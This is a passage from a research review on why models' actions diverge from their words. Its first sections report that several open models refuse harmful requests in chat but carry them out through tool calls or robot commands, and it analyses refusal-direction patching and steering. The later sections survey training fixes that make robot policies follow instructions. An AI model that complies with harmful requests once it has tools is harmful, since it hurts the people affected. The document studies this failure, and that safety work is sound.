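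With tools available, the signal was weaker in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. If we pick one unsafe run and one safe run at random, the unsafe one has the weaker signal 76–86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, they patched it back to its strength in the matching text conversation:

x′ = x + (signal in text − signal with tools) · r

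The table shows the results. The last column gives the share of unsafe calls that disappeared because the model no longer called any tool.

| Model | Refusals in text | Divergence | Unsafe calls reversed by the patch | Reversed by making no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 24% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 90% | 87% |
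| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 34% | 29% |

In four of the five models, restoring the signal reversed only a minority of unsafe calls. In Gemma 3 it reversed 90%, but that represents only about 35 calls, because the model made unsafe calls on just 13% of the 300 prompts. In every model, the patch worked mostly by stopping tool use altogether. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80–96% were unsafe.

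Refusal may influence these calls more than the small effect suggests, because the direction may not capture refusal properly. Removing the direction should make a model refuse less often. It did in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but in Qwen3 refusals in text rose from 78% to 94%, and Gemma 3 also refused more. In Llama, tools had barely weakened the signal, so the patch had little to restore. Gupta and colleagues also note that refusal may depend on several directions or layers, while they restored a single number at one layer.

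Steering with the same direction was just as crude, because adding enough of it to eliminate nearly all unsafe calls also eliminated most harmless ones or made the output incoherent.

### Perception, output format or training

Misidentification explains many individual failures on the physical robot, but RoboHarm's controls show that it doesn't explain the overall drop in refusals. Models that wrote code without receiving any images refused only 25% of requests. Adding a list of the objects to the camera images didn't raise refusals (18% with the list, 19% without). Given the same list, models refused the burner, toaster and power-bank tasks in 172 of 210 samples when they wrote a plan in words, but never when they commanded the gripper. The tool-call studies involved no images either.

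The output format is a more plausible explanation, because a model that writes code or a tool call may be in a mode where refusals are rare. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated several changes that usually occur together. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests under four conditions: in ordinary conversation, with a system prompt describing the model as an agent, with tools visible but an instruction to answer in words, and with an instruction to call a tool.

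Describing the models as agents made little difference to how often they refused. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points in the cleaner version of that test. Telling them to call a tool lowered refusals further, so the required format explains only part of the drop. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in conversation, 55% with tools visible and 10% when told to use one.

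The scoring method changed between conditions, which somewhat weakens the comparison. A language model scored the answers in conversation, but once tools were visible, a program checked for particular tool calls. The drop in the middle condition therefore comes from models that called a tool despite an instruction to reply in words.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests when tools were available. At the same measured level of harmfulness, the models were less likely to refuse with tools than in conversation, as if the threshold for refusing had risen. This resembles the robot results in which a target's name was still readable although the arm went elsewhere. The same caution applies, because each request was worded identically in both settings, so a measure that tracked only the wording would also work in both.

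Sun and colleagues favour the third explanation, that models learned to refuse in chat and the training didn't generalise to action. If so, more training on written refusals should have little effect on tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this with open models that could fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. Training the models to refuse in plain text did reduce the number of pages they fetched. In three combinations of model and training method, it did so without stopping them from fetching pages for harmless tasks. But the models still fetched pages for some harmful requests, and each result comes from a single training run.

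Training in chat therefore partly carries over to action. We would expect no transfer if the explanation were complete, and nearly complete transfer if words and actions shared a single refusal mechanism. In Gupta and colleagues' study, a safety reminder in the system prompt lowered divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3. This suggests that models also have some ability to refuse tool use, which they don't apply by default.

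Training that rewards models for completing tasks with tools may also be a cause. If tools in the training data nearly always come with a task the model should finish, their presence becomes a cue to act. This would explain why visible tools alone reduce refusals. Robot demonstrations teach a similar association, since the recorded operator always carries out the instruction. None of these studies compares models trained with and without examples of refused tool calls, a comparison that would directly test both training explanations.

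The words of the request still clearly influenced the action. Nawal and colleagues found that their seven models fetched the page in 95–100% of cases when asked only to summarise it, but in 8–90% when the request was harmful. Replacing the operation in the harmful requests with a neutral phrase changed the rate of tool use by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for changing the topic and 7 for changing how specific the request was. The effect of the operation ranged from −6 to 40 points between models, so this pattern did not hold for every model.

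Fetching a page is harmless in itself, and refusing to fetch one doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Mistral 7B called the page-fetching tool for only 8% of harmful requests, but when it didn't call the tool, it gave a harmful answer from memory nearly two thirds of the time. A test of whether a concept governs behaviour therefore has to measure the outcome as well as the most visible action.

### What carries over to learned motor policies

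Language agents' actions can differ from their words even when movement poses no difficulty. Gemma 2 could have pressed the button it had calculated, and the models in the tool studies could have skipped the tool call. A VLA may therefore ignore a word it has encoded for reasons other than limited motor skill or the conversion to continuous commands. The earlier experiments with object names also suggest this, because the robots often moved competently towards the wrong object.

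Language agents are less informative about how much a word like "gently" should affect a robot's movement. A refusal or a poker move is a choice between a few named options, and in driving experiments, Lin and colleagues showed that text can control such a choice while hardly affecting a continuous path. *STOCKTAKE* is closer to the robot's problem because the models had to decide how much stock to order, and they often chose poor quantities even when their diagnoses were correct.

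Chat models also differ from VLAs in their training. Developers train chat models extensively to refuse harmful requests, so when a model fails to refuse one while using tools, a learned response hasn't carried over to tool use. Most VLAs have never learned a response to "gently".

The general-purpose models in RoboHarm are a useful intermediate case because they command gripper poses without training on demonstrations of the task. If one of them moved the gripper more slowly towards the plate when the instruction included "gently", it would be using knowledge from its general training rather than copying an operator's speed. That would show that such knowledge can shape a movement when the model writes target positions as text, but not that the action expert of π0.5 can use the same knowledge.

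RoboHarm's refusal rates can't be transferred to VLAs, because a model like π0.5 produces an action chunk every time the program calls it and has no separate output for declining. It could refuse only by holding still, and it would have to learn that from demonstrations in which an operator heard an instruction and deliberately did nothing.

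## Training changes that give words more control

Robots may ignore words because their training recordings pair each scene with only one task, because training rewards the right motor commands however the model arrives at them, or because images supply far more input than the instruction does. Researchers have tried changing each of these. If changing only one makes a robot follow instructions better, it was part of the problem. Most of these experiments count completed tasks, so they reveal more about words that name a target than about words like "gently" that describe how to move.

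### Several tasks in the same scene

The most direct remedy is to record several tasks in each scene. If k tasks start from the same scene, a robot that ignores the instruction can succeed in at most 1/k of its attempts, averaged over the tasks. Hou and Zhao had tested π0.5 on 59 new tasks. For 16 of these, they used a scripted controller to record about 150 demonstrations per task, then fine-tuned the model on different data mixtures.

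| Training tasks | Tested on | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The first row shows only that π0.5 can learn the movement, since a robot with one task needs no instruction. In the second row, the robot succeeded in 14 of 50 attempts. If the five tasks share a scene, a robot that ignored the words would be expected to succeed at most 10 times, so the instruction probably had some effect. The gain in the last row is a single episode out of 80. When training also included the original tasks, success on those tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5% in the largest mixture.

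Hou and Zhao conclude that current VLAs have too little capacity to learn such varied language. LIBERO's Goal suite is evidence against this, because it has ten tasks in one scene and π0.5 completes nearly all of them. The cause may instead be the light fine-tuning (in batches of eight on one consumer graphics card) or the scripted demonstrations. All the new tasks changed objects, places or actions, and none tested manner.

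### Inventing the instructions a robot could have received

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, added new instructions to existing recordings without driving a robot again. Their main data came from wheeled robots moving through buildings and outdoor areas. The method has four steps:

1. A program divides each recording into simple commands such as "turn left" and "go forward".
2. Where one command ends and another begins, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the image and proposes something else the robot could do, such as "turn right at the orange table", along with the matching simple command.
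3. A small policy that has learned only the simple commands generates the next eight steps of movement.
4. The new instruction and movement go into the training data with the original image.

The same image now comes with several instructions and several movements. With c for the simple command, Glossop and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much the instruction reveals about the action:

I(ℓ; A | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

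The first term is large when many commands are possible in one scene, and the second is small when the instruction determines which command to use. If four commands are equally likely at a junction and each instruction fits only one of them, the limit is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. The earlier bound set an upper limit on this quantity, and the new data raise its lower limit.

On 27 instructions in three real environments, the model trained with the extra data succeeded about twice as often as an otherwise identical model, a gain of 27 percentage points. Glossop and colleagues then added 500,000 invented instructions to BridgeData V2 and used it to train a model that controls a robot arm. The extra data again doubled the success rate when the scene contained distracting objects, but made little difference when it didn't. This is good evidence that redundant instructions were part of the cause, since the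 extra data helped only when the image alone did not determine the task.

The invented labels didn't have to be very accurate. Human judges found only 70% of them correct. But the method doesn't create images of what the robot would have seen on the other path, which may limit how well the robot recovers from interruptions. When a person walked in front of the wheeled robot, its success rate fell from 63% to 37%, often because it didn't return to its task.

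Some of the instructions described how to move, such as staying close to a wall, but Glossop and colleagues tested no words for speed or force. *TempoVLA* applies a similar idea to speed, using rescaled demonstrations.

### Labels that describe the movement

*CAST* adds new movements along with new labels. *FineVLA*, by Hu, Huang and colleagues, instead describes recorded movements in more detail. A language model drafted the descriptions and people corrected them, which raised the average label length from 9.3 words to 96.8. The labels specify, for example, which arm moves, which side it approaches from and which way it turns an object.

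Hu and colleagues then trained policies on different mixtures of detailed and ordinary labels and tested them on a real two-armed robot. Each test kept nearly the same scene and changed one detail of the instruction. With an equal mix of the two kinds of label, the score for approach direction rose from 60 to 78 out of 100, for rotation from 76 to 86, and for the choice of arm from 60 to 64. With only detailed labels, the scores were 70, 80 and 60. They suggest that the short, ordinary labels keep the model used to the way people normally phrase a goal.

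Of the tests of these remedies, these come closest to measuring how a robot performs a task, but the scores give partial credit for completing the task, and each variant had only ten trials. The detailed dataset also contained a selection of representative recordings, while the ordinary one contained all of them, so better data may explain part of the gain. The best policy still scored only 10 when asked to use the left hand to place something in the right bowl, a combination absent from training.

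The ten aspects that the labels cover do not include speed or force, and the selection probably removed much of the variation in speed. The software found near-duplicates by comparing movements with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses them in time before measuring how much they differ. Two recordings of the same path at different speeds would therefore look alike, and the dataset might keep only one. This saves effort when labelling paths, but a model needs the contrast between speeds to learn what "slowly" means.

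### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

LangForce leaves the data alone and changes the objective. Lian and colleagues compare how probable the recorded action is for a policy that sees the instruction and for one that sees only the scene. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of this ratio can be written in two ways:

log [π(A | o, ℓ) / p(A | o)] = log p(ℓ | A, o) − log p(ℓ | o)

The left side is zero if the instruction makes no difference to the action. The right side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the action. If a policy gave an action a probability of 0.6 with the instruction and 0.1 without it (invented numbers), the ratio would be 6, and its base-2 logarithm would be about 2.6 bits. The average of this logarithm over the data is the mutual information in the earlier bound.

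To get both predictions from one network, Lian and colleagues add 64 tokens called action queries, which pass information from the backbone to the action expert. Each token can attend only to earlier ones. If the queries come before the instruction, they see only the image, and if they come after it, they see both. The training loss is

L = 0.7 · L(with instruction) + 0.3 · L(without) − 0.1 · R

The first two terms are ordinary imitation losses. R stands in for the right side of the equation above. It is the backbone's log-probability for the instruction given the image and the queries, minus its log-probability for the instruction given the image alone.

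In SimplerEnv, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. A version with the queries but without the new objective reached 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the objective. A test on a real arm is more relevant to language because the scene contained four kinds of vegetable and the instruction specified which one to pick up. The robot succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the baseline. With a red block absent from the demonstrations, success rose from 2 to 9 out of 30.

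The equation may not explain these gains, however. Lian and colleagues compute R with the queries placed before the instruction, so the queries depend only on the image and can't add any information about the instruction that the image lacks. R therefore seems to reward guessing the instruction from the scene, which is close to the shortcut it was meant to discourage. It might instead help by preserving the backbone's ability to handle language. In Lian and colleagues' examples, the baseline answered text questions with gibberish after robot training, while their model still answered sensibly.

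They also report that the instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite are harder for their model to predict from the image than for the baseline, at 9.47 nats per token against 8.51 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They take this as a sign that their model has kept a healthy uncertainty about the task. But the difference is weak evidence of how well either model has judged the scene, because both predict the sentence far worse than someone who knew the ten tasks would. Ten equally likely instructions carry only 2.3 nats in total.

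The second prediction makes training somewhat slower but adds nothing at run time. Lian and colleagues did not measure manner.

### Amplifying the instruction while the robot moves

Fang and colleagues contrast the same two predictions at run time, in a method they call Counterfactual Action Guidance. With A for the predicted action chunk,

guided A = A(without instruction) + ω · [A(with instruction) − A(without instruction)]

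π0.7 uses this kind of guidance for its labels, and here it is applied to the whole instruction and to the finished action chunk. Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary prediction. Fang and colleagues set it to 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. The prediction without the instruction can come from the same model with the text removed, or from a second model fine-tuned without text.

On LIBERO-CF, π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of episodes without guidance, in 40.5% when one model made both predictions, and in 46.3% when a second model made one of them. Its task success rose from 13.2% without guidance to 16.8% with one model and 21.7% with two. Guidance helped OpenVLA-OFT much less. With two models, it completed the old task in 41.0% of episodes, down from 78.6%, but the requested task in only 2.1%, up from 0.4%, so weakening its habit was not enough to make it able to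 do the requested task reliably.

Guidance works better when the robot has practised the requested task at least a little. Fang and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four less familiar tasks on a real arm, alongside 20 of the usual task in each scene. Adding up their results gives:

| Demonstrations per less familiar task | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
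| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

A second demonstration helped about as much as guidance did, and the two together helped more than either alone.

Developers usually prepare a model for this kind of guidance by deleting the instruction at random during training. When Fang and colleagues did this, the share of episodes in which π0.5 touched the requested object fell from 39.3% to 9.5% in one suite, even with guidance. Training the model to act without instructions apparently strengthened the scene shortcut.

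Guidance raises the time per action chunk from 80 milliseconds to 127. Using the second model raises it to 133 milliseconds and nearly doubles the memory needed. If ω is too large, the movements become inaccurate. The tests with moved objects also showed that amplifying a whole instruction can amplify a wrong association along with the right one.

Fang and colleagues didn't test manner words, but their formula can be used to roughly estimate the effect. To amplify "slowly", the instruction should be compared with the same sentence without that word. Suppose π0.5 normally moves the hand 4 millimetres per command and "slowly" reduces this to 3.9. At ω = 1.5, the hand would move 3.85 millimetres, a change nobody would notice.

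### Learning movements without pictures

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, suspected that images drown out the instruction during training. To check, they trained a small VLA on short movements with labels such as "lower the object downward toward the target", then kept the instruction and the robot's state fixed while changing the image. They measured how often the hand moved in the instructed direction, and how far apart the movements for different instructions ended:

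separation = average distance between endpoints for different instructions / average distance for the same instruction

A separation of 1 means that the instruction makes no visible difference.

| Image | Moves in the instructed direction | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| The original one | 98% | 2.35 |
| None | 63% | 1.03 |
| Another from the same scene | 66% | 1.13 |
| From a recording of the opposite movement | 35% | 1.03 |

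Without the image, the movements for "up" and "down" became nearly indistinguishable, though a missing image is also unlike anything in training. The last row is stronger evidence because that image was an ordinary one. The robot followed it more often than it followed the words, in a task where the words alone specified the direction. (The image also conflicted with the robot's own joint readings, which may have added to the confusion.)

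Their remedy is to pretrain the model without images, on the objective

log π(A | s, ℓ)

where s is only the state of the robot's joints and gripper. The state reveals much less about the task than a picture does, so the model has to use the instruction to predict the movement. For the data, Lin and colleagues had a vision-language model cut 9,560 existing demonstrations into short segments and describe each one. Human annotators kept 33,116 of the 56,899 candidates.

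All the models then received the same fine-tuning with images. The fairest comparison is with a model pretrained on the same segments with the images included. The simulated results below are success rates on LIBERO and MetaWorld, another benchmark of robot-arm tasks.

| Pretraining | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 92.9% | 23 of 60 |
| Segments with images | 79.8% | 94.4% | 29 of 60 |
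| Segments without images | 83.0% | 95.3% | 49 of 60 |
| Both kinds mixed | 87.5% | 95.8% | 50 of 60 |

Removing the images helped most on the real robot, where the instruction specified one of four buttons, three places on a shelf or nine squares of a grid, and the starting scene did not indicate which was correct. This supports the suspicion that the images had kept the model from learning how the words should affect its movement.

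Lin and colleagues repeated the direction test after pretraining. Without any image, the hand moved in the instructed direction in 99% of cases, and in 95% when the joint readings came from the opposite movement. But this model had never relied on images, so the test was much easier for it than for the first model. They don't report the test with a conflicting image after the final fine-tuning, when the shortcut could return. They measured the direction of movements but not their speed or force.

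### Action tokens that preserve verbs

A word can also lose its influence when the robot's movement is encoded. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) studied 27,271 recordings from BridgeData V2 with 17 verbs, such as "push", "fold" and "sweep". They trained classifiers to guess the verb and estimated the mutual information between the verb and each classifier's input.

The original movements contained 1.26 bits of information about the verb. Some of that information was lost when each of three tokenizers, OpenVLA's bins, FAST and VQ-VAE, turned the movements into action tokens, and stronger compression generally lost more. A VQ-VAE encoder turns a stretch of movement into a vector, then replaces that vector with the closest match it can build from a learned list of vectors. A decoder rebuilds the movement from the match. Training penalises numerical errors in the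 rebuilt movement, but a numerically small error may erase the difference between two verbs.

Much of what a verb describes, however, is visible in its result. Adding the movement to the first and last images gave only 0.059 more bits of information about the verb, while adding the images to the movement gave 0.282 more bits.

SALT, their alternative, is a VQ-VAE with one more term in its loss:

L = L(reconstruction) + L(code) + λ · L(language)

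L(language) = −(1/n) · Σₜ log p(wₜ | earlier words, action vectors)

During training, a frozen language model receives the tokenizer's code for a movement and has to write the matching instruction. The loss is high when the code lacks information the model needs for this, and training adjusts the tokenizer to reduce the loss. Li and colleagues discard the language model after training, so the method adds no computation when the robot acts.

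The same small VLA was trained with each of three tokenizers at similar compression, and each resulting policy was run for 96 simulated episodes. The verb score in the table averages a classifier's accuracy (F1) over all verbs, so rare verbs count as much as common ones. Uncoded movements score 53.0.

| Tokenizer | Reconstruction error | Verb score | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 0.113 | 30.3 | 30 of 96 (31.2%) |
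| VQ-VAE | 0.080 | 37.3 | 41 of 96 (42.7%) |
| SALT | 0.088 | 39.1 | 69 of 96 (71.9%) |

SALT and the VQ-VAE differ only in the language term, so that term is a plausible cause of the 28 extra successes. It is less clear that the gain came from better verbs. The verb score rose by only 1.8 points, and all four test tasks involved putting or stacking something. The instructions also name objects and places, so the language term may have improved the code in some other way. Li and colleagues say they haven't established the mechanism. They didn't swap instructions, so the experiment shows that the robot succeeds more often, but not whether it follows instructions more closely.

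The codes capture something of how an action looks. One code was almost exclusive to "flip" (98%), and another grouped "turn" with "lever vertical to front", another description of the same action. But Li and colleagues tested no adverbs. Tokenizers probably preserve large differences in speed anyway, because fast and slow movements consist of very different numbers. SALT also requires a tokenizer that can learn, which excludes bins and FAST, and it doesn't apply to the continuous output of an action expert like π0.5's.

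### How the remedies compare

The gains can't be ranked, because the baselines, robots and tasks all differ. The costs and the relevance to manner are easier to compare.

| Remedy | What changes | Main cost | Was manner measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Zhao | More tasks per scene | New demonstrations, lower success on old tasks | No |
| *CAST* | Invented instructions and movements | Generating the data, some wrong labels | Route only |
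| *FineVLA* | Detailed labels | Human checking | Approach, rotation and choice of arm |
| LangForce | Training objective | A second prediction during training | No |
| Counterfactual Action Guidance | Calculation at run time | 1.6 to 1.7 times the delay, up to 1.9 times the memory | No |
| *LA4VLA* | Pretraining without images | Segmenting and checking data | Direction only |
| SALT | Action code | A language model during tokenizer training | Verbs in the code, not in the robot's behaviour |

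The best evidence about causes comes from *CAST* and *LA4VLA*, which each changed one feature of the training data. Both found the largest benefit when the scene alone did not determine the task, which fits the information bound. Results from guidance also show that words still have some influence after ordinary training, though too little, at least for objects and places.

Manner words such as "gently" may need a different remedy from object names. The recordings for π0.5 contain many movements towards mugs and plates, with labels that name them, so LangForce and guidance have a link between words and movements to strengthen. There may be no such link for "gently", in which case these methods would have little effect. A method that supplies new pairs of words and movements could create the link, as the force labels in *Tabero* did. Invented instructions like those in *CAST* could do the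 same for "slowly", provided the policy that generates the movements can produce both slow and fast versions.
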